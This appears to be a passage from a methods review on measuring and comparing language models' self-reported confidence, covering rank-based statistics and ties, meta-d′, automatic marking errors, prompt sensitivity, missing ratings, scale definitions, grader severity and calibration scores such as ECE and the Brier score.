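Goff's *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (2022) examines what researchers can learn about causes when people interpret a scale differently. Each person has a reporting function that turns hidden happiness into a rating. The function can have any shape as long as more happiness never lowers the rating. Goff compares lottery winners with people who played and lost. Because chance decides who wins, the two groups should have similar reporting functions on average. With language models, researchers can balance the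 reporting functions exactly by running every model in both conditions.

Under these conditions, the difference in mean ratings is a sum of the individual effects on happiness, weighted by numbers that are zero or positive. If all the effects have the same direction, the difference in means can't have the opposite direction, whatever the reporting functions are, though its size still depends on the labels. This is consistent with the failure of means in comparisons between models, because when a treatment moves everyone the same way, the cumulative distributions before and after it don't cross, and Kaiser and Vendrik's rule then guarantees the order of the means.

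If a treatment raises some people's happiness and lowers others', the ratings don't determine the average effect or even its direction. The same problem can arise when a document changes models' certainty. Suppose a document has the same effect on P and Q, raising hidden certainty from 15 to 35 on one question and lowering it from 95 to 55 on another, so average certainty falls by 10. P's mean rating falls, because its ratings go from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 3, but Q's mean rating rises, because its ratings go from 2 to 4 and stay at 5.

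Comparing the sizes of two effects requires more caution. Goff shows that their ratio is meaningful for causes that vary continuously, such as income, because the same people's thresholds determine the weights on both effects. The argument is weaker for causes that are either present or absent, such as a document. In Goff's simulations, such causes seriously distorted the ratio only when their effects were larger than is plausible for happiness. A document that contains the answer could plausibly have an effect that large on a model's certainty, so distortion is a greater concern here.

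When a document supports some answers and contradicts others, it is better to analyse the two groups of questions separately, because the effects within each group are more likely to share a direction. The groups have to be chosen from the document's content, not from the ratings.

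## What can still go wrong with rank-based results

AUROC, gamma and risk–coverage curves use only the order of a model's ratings. They still depend on how the software treats ties, which questions the model got wrong, and whether the answers were marked correctly. Each of these can distort a result that passes the relabelling test.

### Ties

Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct confidence values when it classified 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that rejecting the lowest-rated 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Because there were so few distinct ratings, the next available cutoff rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. Anyone who needed 98% accuracy therefore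 had to reject another sixth of all the answers.

Ties can also distort a summary of the whole curve. An accuracy–rejection curve shows the same information as a risk–coverage curve, but plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected, so a larger area under it is better. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer has been rejected. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next cutoff.

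The table compares two models that each got ten of 15 answers right. The first model, from the previous section, used three different ratings, while the second gave every answer the same rating.

| Model | Accuracy with 0% rejected | 27% rejected | 60% rejected | 100% rejected | Linear area | Stepwise area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ratings | 67% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating | 67% | no cutoff | no cutoff | 100% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

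With linear interpolation, the model with useless ratings gets the best score. The straight line from 67% to 100% includes accuracies that the model can't reach, since rejecting half of its answers at random would leave its expected accuracy at 67%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect when they compared five confidence signals from Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. One signal, consistency sampling, is the share of four sampled answers that agree, so it has very few possible values. It had the largest area with linear interpolation (0.808) and the smallest with stepwise interpolation (0.683). With stepwise interpolation, stated confidence fell from second to fourth, and token probability, which had almost no ties, rose from last to third while its area stayed at 0.723. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling also fell from first to last among four signals.

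They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is much safer but slightly too strict, because it assumes that a user must accept or reject all the answers with a given rating together. A user could also choose among them at random. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers, which gives areas of about 0.77 and 0.67 for the two models in the table.

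Counting each tied pair as half treats ties fairly in AUROC, because breaking ties at random would give the same result on average. But a program that sorts the ratings and leaves tied answers in file order could report anything from 0.52 to 0.82 for the first model, whose AUROC is 0.67.

Someone with access to token probabilities can break most ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, which turned the eight values into 630. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting only 28.1% of answers. This method doesn't help someone who has only the written ratings.

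### Comparing two models' AUROCs

AUROC compares a model's ratings of its correct answers with its ratings of its wrong ones. Two models that take the same test usually get different questions wrong, so their AUROCs measure performance on different sorting problems. A weak model may fail many questions that are plainly too hard for it, and those errors are easy to flag. A strong model's few errors may be on questions that look no harder than the ones it gets right.

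The mix of questions can change AUROC even for a single model. Suppose a model gets half of 100 hard questions right. It then gets all of 100 very easy questions right and rates each of those answers 9.

| Answers | Rated 9 | Rated 8 | Rated 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions, correct | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Hard questions, wrong | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Easy questions, correct | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On the hard questions alone, AUROC is 0.60 and gamma is 0.38. Including the easy questions raises both to 0.87, because the model rates its confidence in every easy answer higher than in any wrong one. The model is no better at finding its errors, all of which are on the hard questions. It has only shown that it can tell very easy questions from hard ones.

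*Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates 100,000 questions of evenly spread difficulty, with ten answers to each, and a rater that bases its ratings only on each question's true difficulty. The rater's AUROC is 0.83, even though it gives the same rating to right and wrong answers to the same question.

Real models' ratings may also depend more on the question than on the answer. Kim and Kang asked five open models to rate their confidence in a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models gave the correct answer more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.55. When the models rated their own answers to different questions, their AUROC averaged 0.70. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different answers, but it suggests that much of the 0.70 reflects the difficulty of the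 questions.

Such ratings are still useful for deciding which answers to recheck, but they are weaker evidence that one model detects its own errors better than another does. It would be fairer to compute AUROC separately for easy, medium and hard questions, using other models' results to measure difficulty. Another option is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so that both AUROCs compare the same two sets of questions, but this discards every question that only one model got right.

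Accurate models also make few errors, which makes their AUROC imprecise. In Meyer, Rossi and colleagues' test on 99 trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight. Each wrong answer therefore accounted for a ninth or an eighth of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares, and changing its rating could move AUROC by up to 0.11 for DeepSeek Flash or 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.

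### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Psychologists face the same problem with people, as *The future of metacognition research* explains. The usual remedy applies to tasks with two choices, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It starts from d′, a measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive sentences labelled positive, and F is the share of negative sentences labelled positive. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share below it. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2.

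The theory behind d′ assumes that each sentence produces some amount of evidence and that the answer depends on which side of a threshold the evidence falls on. Evidence far from the threshold is more likely to give a correct answer, so an ideal rater would be more confident there. d′ therefore determines how well an ideal rater's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means the ratings reflected only part of the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means they reflected all of it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on information beyond what determined the answer.

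Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use this ratio for language models whenever the task allows it. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks with at least 10,000 trials each, using a five-point confidence scale. All nine ratios were above 0.5 but clearly below 1. GPT-5 was much better at detecting whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence, with a d′ more than twice that of either other model. Its ratio on that task was only slightly higher, and the difference was too uncertain to matter in practice, so it was not clearly better at using the available evidence to judge its answers.

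The ratio has weaknesses even in two-choice tasks. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) showed that it still depends somewhat on task performance and gives inconsistent values when the same people are tested repeatedly. But *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found no measure that clearly outperformed the ratio. All five measures that made no adjustment for task performance depended strongly on it.

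The meta-d′/d′ ratio is much harder to justify for open-ended questions, where a model can give any answer. Answering them doesn't require the model to tell two kinds of item apart, so there is no d′ to calculate. Cacioli (2026) first used the ratio in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* to compare four small open models on factual questions. That analysis treated correct and wrong answers as the two kinds, so it derived both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. Cacioli withdrew the ratio in a later version of the paper.

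Calculated this way, the ratio stays close to 1 for every model. The remaining differences between models mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among correct answers or among wrong ones. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models by the ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by that difference in spread, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

The efficiency figures in Dai and Wang have the same problem. As published, their d′ is z of the share of correct answers rated above a cutoff, minus z of the share of wrong answers rated above it. Their meta-d′ uses the same formula with a possibly different cutoff. If the two cutoffs are the same, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is exactly 1 for every model. Their questions were also not two-choice tasks. MMLU questions, for example, have four options, and GSM8K questions require a number. The reported ratios, from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for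 GPT-5.2, therefore don't show how much of the available evidence each model used.

This also weakens the case for their 0–20 scale. Meta-d′ in their formula still measures how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers at one cutoff, but the cutoff works differently across scales. They counted ratings above 90% or 95% of the range as high confidence. On a 0–10 scale, only a 10 is above either cutoff, while on a 0–20 scale, a 19 is above the 90% cutoff but not the 95% one. Part of the 0–20 scale's apparent advantage may come from where the cutoff falls. Comparing the AUROC of each scale would avoid this problem and wouldn't require d′.

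*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also uses the ratio and builds on Cacioli's earlier analysis, so its results need the same scrutiny.

### When the marking is wrong

Cacioli replaced the ratio with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that a confidence signal removes. This measure of informativeness is 0 if the signal carries no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. It works for open questions, but it still depends on the mix of questions. In the example with the easy questions, it is 0.03 for the hard questions alone and 0.40 for all 200. In Cacioli's data, the four models rank in the same order by this measure as by AUROC.

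In the new measure's initial results on 5,000 trivia questions, less accurate models had more informative confidence signals, with Mistral 7B at one extreme and Gemma 2 9B at the other. The signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, not a written rating.

Much of that pattern came from the automatic marking. The program accepted an answer only if it matched, or nearly matched, a listed correct answer. It often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, which penalised models that wrote more. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

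In July 2026, Cacioli published a correction that also accepts any reply containing a listed answer as an unbroken sequence of words. Agreement with the human judgements rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The table shows the results for the trivia questions before and after the correction.

| Model | Accuracy | Informativeness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.839 → 0.847 |
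| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.831 → 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.855 → 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.747 → 0.760 |

Mistral fell from first to third in informativeness. On a second set of 3,000 questions, its score fell from 0.243 to 0.085, which puts it last in the published table, although Cacioli writes in the text that Gemma 2 was the least informative on both sets. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was zero on the second set. Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship, but Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) still cites the "fully inverted rankings".

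All four signals were still least informative on science and technology questions, and models with more informative signals still gained more from answering only their top half of questions. Llama 3 base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma 2's from 62.7% to 80.1%. The order of the models is still provisional, however. People checked 630 more replies from seven models and found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

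The same marking errors would affect written ratings. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right and have a true AUROC of 0.80. If the program wrongly marks 53% of one model's correct answers as incorrect, and 26% of the other's, whatever their ratings, the measured AUROCs will be about 0.67 and 0.72, so the models would seem to differ although their ratings are equally good.

Marking errors can also raise AUROC if they correlate with the confidence signal. Mistral's AUROC was too high before the correction, probably because the correct answers the program marked wrong tended to have lower token probabilities than the ones it accepted.

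These problems also occur with larger models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues checked by hand every answer their program had marked wrong on 100 trivia questions. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one was on a disputed question. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 12, three were correct and one was on a disputed question. When the program marks a correct answer wrong, a high confidence rating for that answer looks like overconfidence.

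The prompt can also cause marking errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with several prompts, including one that asked for reasoning before the answer. Their program looked for the answer at the start of the reply or of its last line. On one set of science questions, five models' accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Changing only the marking rule recovered most of the lost accuracy.

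Anyone comparing models should therefore have people check a sample of each model's answers, including some that the program marked correct, mainly to see whether the program's error rate differs between models.

### Does the order survive a new prompt?

If a small change in wording reorders a model's ratings, the order depends as much on the prompt as on the answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested for this by keeping each answer fixed and asking for confidence again with two new prompts. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, using different wording and a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted that from 1.

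| Model | New prompt | Mean change | Answers that crossed 0.8 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 0.920 → 0.944 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4.0% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% | 0.959 → 0.927 or 0.909 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 6.1% | 0.959 → 0.909 or 0.927 |

The paper reports Sonnet's two new AUROCs together, without identifying which prompt produced each one. With only eight or nine errors per model, all of these changes could come from one or two wrong answers. Sonnet's ratings could also vary from run to run, and the study had no repeat run of the original prompt to measure how much.

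The average changes and the cutoff crossings also don't measure order. If every rating fell by 0.05, some answers would cross the cutoff, but their order would stay the same. A direct test would compute gamma and tau-b between a model's ratings of the same answers under two prompts, then do the same for two runs of one prompt. Any extra disagreement between prompts would be due to the wording.

The ranking of two models may also depend on when they rate their confidence. When the models stated their confidence along with the answer, DeepSeek Flash had the higher AUROC (0.956, against 0.937 for Sonnet). When they rated the finished answer in a separate request, Sonnet had the higher AUROC (0.959, against 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash). Both differences are uncertain because there were few errors.

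Larger format changes sometimes have little effect. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replaced a 1–10 scale with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent". They converted the phrases back to numbers and measured agreement with the original ratings using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of values are identical. For confidence, the correlation was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for a Qwen3 30B reasoning model and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B.

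This is some of the best evidence that ratings on a 1–10 scale are more than an effect of the format, although the ends of the scale were labelled. But the intraclass correlation uses the distances between ratings, so it fails the relabelling test. A few very low ratings can also account for much of a high correlation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided rank correlations because many ties can make them unreliable. Reporting gamma, tau-b and the share of tied pairs together would have shown how much of the order survived.

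In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, stated confidence also changed little across ten versions of the instruction to answer. On two of its question sets, a model's confidence in equivalent answers had an average standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 on a 0–1 scale. But a model that always wrote 0.95 would have had a standard deviation of zero, so this stability doesn't show that the order of the ratings is informative.

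Kim and Kang found that prompts can also change which confidence signal looks better. On average, token probability separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence after a bare question, but better after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most of that change came from the instruction in the prompt, even when it asked only for a short answer. The better signal clearly switched in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

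Confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied two correct forms of the same answer, the models' confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first alternative on the list. In a study where models rate supplied answers, differences in wording could therefore reorder equally correct answers.

### Missing ratings

Every rank-based statistic leaves out answers without a readable rating by default. This can bias the result, because ratings are rarely missing at random. In Kim and Kang's study, the worst case was Ministral 3 8B on TruthfulQA, where 10.2% of replies were unusable. Long answers often reached the length limit before the model wrote its confidence.

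Missing ratings can also depend on a single prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for confidence in a follow-up request and recorded how often they could read a number in the reply. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable rating for only 0.2% of film-review sentences and 0.6% of news items. With three other prompts, the share ranged from 29% to 100% across question sets. Averaging over all the prompts would give 60% to 70% and hide the near-total failure of one of them. Reports therefore need to give the share of readable ratings separately for each model, prompt and question set.

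Worst-case limits show how much missing ratings could change AUROC. Suppose the 15 answers with an AUROC of 0.67 came from a 1–5 scale, and the model also gave one correct and one wrong answer without ratings. AUROC would be lowest if the missing ratings were 1 for the correct answer and 5 for the wrong one, and highest if they were the other way round. With only two of 17 ratings missing, AUROC could therefore be as low as 0.55 or as high as 0.74. If two models' ranges overlap, the missing ratings alone could account for the difference between their AUROCs.

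The right treatment of missing ratings also depends on how the ratings will be used. If a system sends every unrated answer to a person, those answers should be ranked last when measuring how well the system works. Ranking them last would give a misleading measure of the model's confidence, especially for the small models described earlier, whose ratings were missing more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. Asking again for only the rating, with the answer fixed, may recover some missing ratings, but this is a different prompt and may not produce the rating the model would have given the first time.

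## Giving ratings a shared meaning

Rank-based analyses can't show whether a 9 from one model means more than a 7 from another, because that comparison needs numbers with a shared meaning. Researchers can define the numbers in the prompt before collecting ratings. If they already have the ratings, they can work out what each number has meant in practice, as long as they know which answers were correct.

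### Defining every level

The cheapest remedy is to add a few lines to the prompt that define each number. A five-level scale could look like this:

| Rating | Definition in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | Of 100 answers with this much confidence, 95 or more would be correct |
| 4 | 80 to 94 would be correct |
| 3 | 60 to 79 would be correct |
| 2 | 40 to 59 would be correct |
| 1 | Fewer than 40 would be correct |

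The levels' ranges don't overlap, and they are narrower at the top because models give most of their ratings there. In the ten-level scale from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a probability of 0.9 fits both "Highly likely" and "Almost certain". Each question in that study had four options, so the most likely option always has a probability of at least 0.25, and the two levels below 0.2 should never apply.

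Definitions give ratings a shared meaning only if every model follows them the same way. Most of the evidence on this comes from models rating texts or political parties, not their own confidence.

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had eight models place Middle Eastern political parties on scales from −10 to +10, with and without written definitions. Both versions labelled the two ends of each scale. The definitions reduced the average gap between two models by about an eighth, from 2.43 to 2.12 points. Some of the remaining disagreement had nothing to do with the scale. For example, when rating a Syrian group's stance towards "the regime", the models disagreed about whether that meant the government the group had overthrown or the one it now led.

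Fuller definitions also helped newer models on a harder task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with human raters. A long prompt that described each scale value reduced the average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a 1–7 scale. It made almost no difference to sentiment ratings, which already agreed closely with the human ones. The long prompt also added examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the definitions may account for only part of the gain. The choice of model affected the ratings more than the prompt or the scale did.

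The results for confidence itself are mixed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares the ten-level scale with numbers from 0 to 100 in four models. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 in more than 98% of its numerical ratings, while its ratings on the ten-level scale varied enough to analyse. But the defined levels did not generally separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the numbers did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for the levels and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration generally got worse when models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing from a list of ranges.

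### Definitions compete with number habits

A model may misread a scale whose ends aren't labeled in words. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer a European survey as if they were people from 30 countries. For most questions, the prompt gave only a range of numbers. On 13 questions, higher numbers meant less of what was being measured, and one of the models ranked the countries backwards on 10 of them. The unlabeled scale seems to have been the cause, because naming its two ends largely removed the problem. Telling the model the person's country made its rankings on these questions worse when the scale had only numbers, but improved them on 8 of the 10 questions that Wang retested with named ends.

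Most models probably use higher numbers to mean more confidence. An AUROC well below 0.5 would suggest that a model does not.

Even when every level has a definition, the numbers themselves can affect the rating. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade texts on ordinary scales and on reversed ones, where 1 meant excellent and the highest number meant poor. A model that followed the definitions would give the same grades once the reversed scores were converted back. Because models sometimes change their grades even when the scale stays the same, the researchers also repeated the ordinary version.

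Gemma 4 31B repeated its own grades for 97.7% of summaries, but its reversed grades matched the originals for only 80.8%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, so reversal itself had a much smaller effect. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test set, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

Kim and colleagues suggest grading in both directions and averaging the results after conversion. For confidence ratings, an average makes sense only if the levels stand for probabilities, because it depends on the distances between them. The model could also write the name of a level instead of its number, as in the ten-level prompt, although models may favor certain words too.

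### Same rubric, different severity

Essay grading is a stricter test of shared definitions because every model rates the same texts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model graded every essay three times using the official rubric, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills.

The models' average grades were up to 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human grades were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure this difference in severity, because subtracting 200 points from every grade a model gives would leave its correlation unchanged.

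The human grades came from online practice platforms, so they don't firmly establish which models were too severe. But the 219-point spread between models doesn't depend on those grades. On a second set of essays, written in English, the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

These results only partly apply to confidence ratings. An essay has the same quality whichever model grades it, so a consistent difference in grades must come from the graders. But each model rates confidence in its own answers, and one may have good reason to be more confident than another. A definition such as "80 to 94 of 100 answers would be correct" also leaves less to interpretation than a description of good writing. Still, LifeEval found large differences between models even with a fully defined probability, so a shared definition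 isn't enough to assume measurement invariance.

Reference essays with known human grades removed part of the error. Without them, the models' average error (root mean square) was 191 points. Correcting each model by its average difference from the human grades reduced this to 167 points with 10 reference essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first 10. The rest of the error remained because the models also disagreed with the human graders about which essays were better.

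That remaining error matters for decisions about single essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction with 100 reference essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A similar correction to confidence ratings could make two models' averages agree but still leave many answers on the wrong side of a cutoff.

### New versions need a new check

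Severity can also change when a developer updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had stayed the same. Some changes raised scores and others lowered them, so newer models don't consistently grade more severely.

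Grading the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays. A set of reference items could similarly show when a new model version uses the confidence scale differently. Each item would pair a question with a supplied answer, so that a rating couldn't change just because the new version answered differently. Detecting changes in models with a strong default rating would probably require more than 20 items, because many of their ratings would stay the same.

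Such a check detects a change in the ratings but doesn't explain it. The new version may be more confident in the supplied answers, or it may just write higher numbers. Either way, any cutoff or correction based on the old version's ratings needs to be checked again. Researchers should collect ratings of the reference items while a version is still available, because access can end unexpectedly. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped accepting requests partway through Sunkavalli's study.

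### Asking for a probability and scoring it

Asking a model for the probability that its answer is correct defines every value on the scale, so the results can show how well the model used the scale.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of the fit between stated probabilities and accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups with similar stated probabilities, usually ten groups of equal width:

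ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |mean stated probability − accuracy|

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, doesn't need groups. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model states 0.9 for 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 0.7 for another 50, of which 30 are correct. The model is 10 points too confident in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10, and its Brier score is 0.21. If it had stated 0.7 for all 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 70 were correct, but its Brier score would still be 0.21. Stating 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would also give an ECE of zero, but would lower the Brier score to 0.20. ECE doesn't distinguish these last two cases, although only the 0.8 and 0.6 ratings help anyone find the errors.

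The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a rater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it assigns. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16 (lower is better), while stating 1 gives 0.20. But scoring the ratings afterwards gives a model no incentive to be accurate unless the prompt mentions the rule or training rewards good scores.

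ffrench-Constant and colleagues used both measures in July 2026 on 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. Their 200 private questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt defined 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The last column below is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time.

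| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score from stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
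| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
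| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column is approximate for the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models, because they refused some questions and the scoring counted each refusal as a 25% guess.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, which makes a low score easier to reach. Opus's score was better than its value in the last column by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, so Opus's ratings contributed more to its score. GPT-5 at standard effort had a slightly lower ECE than either, so the choice of measure also affects which model ranks first.

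ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a score of 0.1875, which someone would get on average by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five models did worse. This comparison is too harsh, because the Brier score penalises accuracy near 50%. A model that was right 57.8% of the time, like Claude Sonnet 4, and always stated that figure would score 0.244, although it would be perfectly calibrated and far more accurate than a guesser. By the standard in the last column, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than a constant rating, with Gemini 2.5 Pro about level.

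Difficulty also affects both measures in other ways. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of zero on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.30 on questions it gets right 60% of the time. The calculations were easy for nearly all the models, which also rated them well, so a test with more calculations would have improved most models' scores. Scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable. Even on the same questions, a difference between two models can come from which questions were hard for each.

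### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each training question and measured the share that matched the most common answer. They then trained the model to state, as its confidence, the accuracy that usually went with that share.

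On new questions from the same three subject areas, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy hardly changed. On a set of grade-school math problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at least three-quarters of the answers wrong, so these ratings had unusually large room to improve. The rise in AUROC shows that training changed the order of the ratings as well as their level, so a trained model needs its own inspection table, like any other new version.

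The gains were smaller in medicine, law and common misconceptions, which the training had not covered. Training a model to rate single answers also didn't reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to choose didn't reliably improve its ratings. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that confidence training carried over between reasoning tasks, and between tasks of finding or copying information. But when a model was trained on one of these kinds of task and tested on the other, both its calibration and its accuracy got worse. A trained model's rating of 0.8 may therefore be reliable on one kind of question but not on another.

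### Mapping each model's ratings to its accuracy

A researcher can use labelled questions (questions whose correct answers are known) to give even bare ratings a shared meaning after the fact. The researcher replaces each rating with the model's accuracy at that rating, taken from the model's inspection table. Suppose two models each answer 300 labelled questions.

| Model | Rating | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Standard error | Mapped value |
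|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| A | 9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| A | 8 | 75 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| A | 7 | 25 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| B | 8 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| B | 7 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| B | 6 | 75 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

A 9 from model A and a 7 from model B both map to 0.80, so on questions like these, either answer has about an 80% chance of being right. An 8 maps to 0.61 for A and 0.90 for B.

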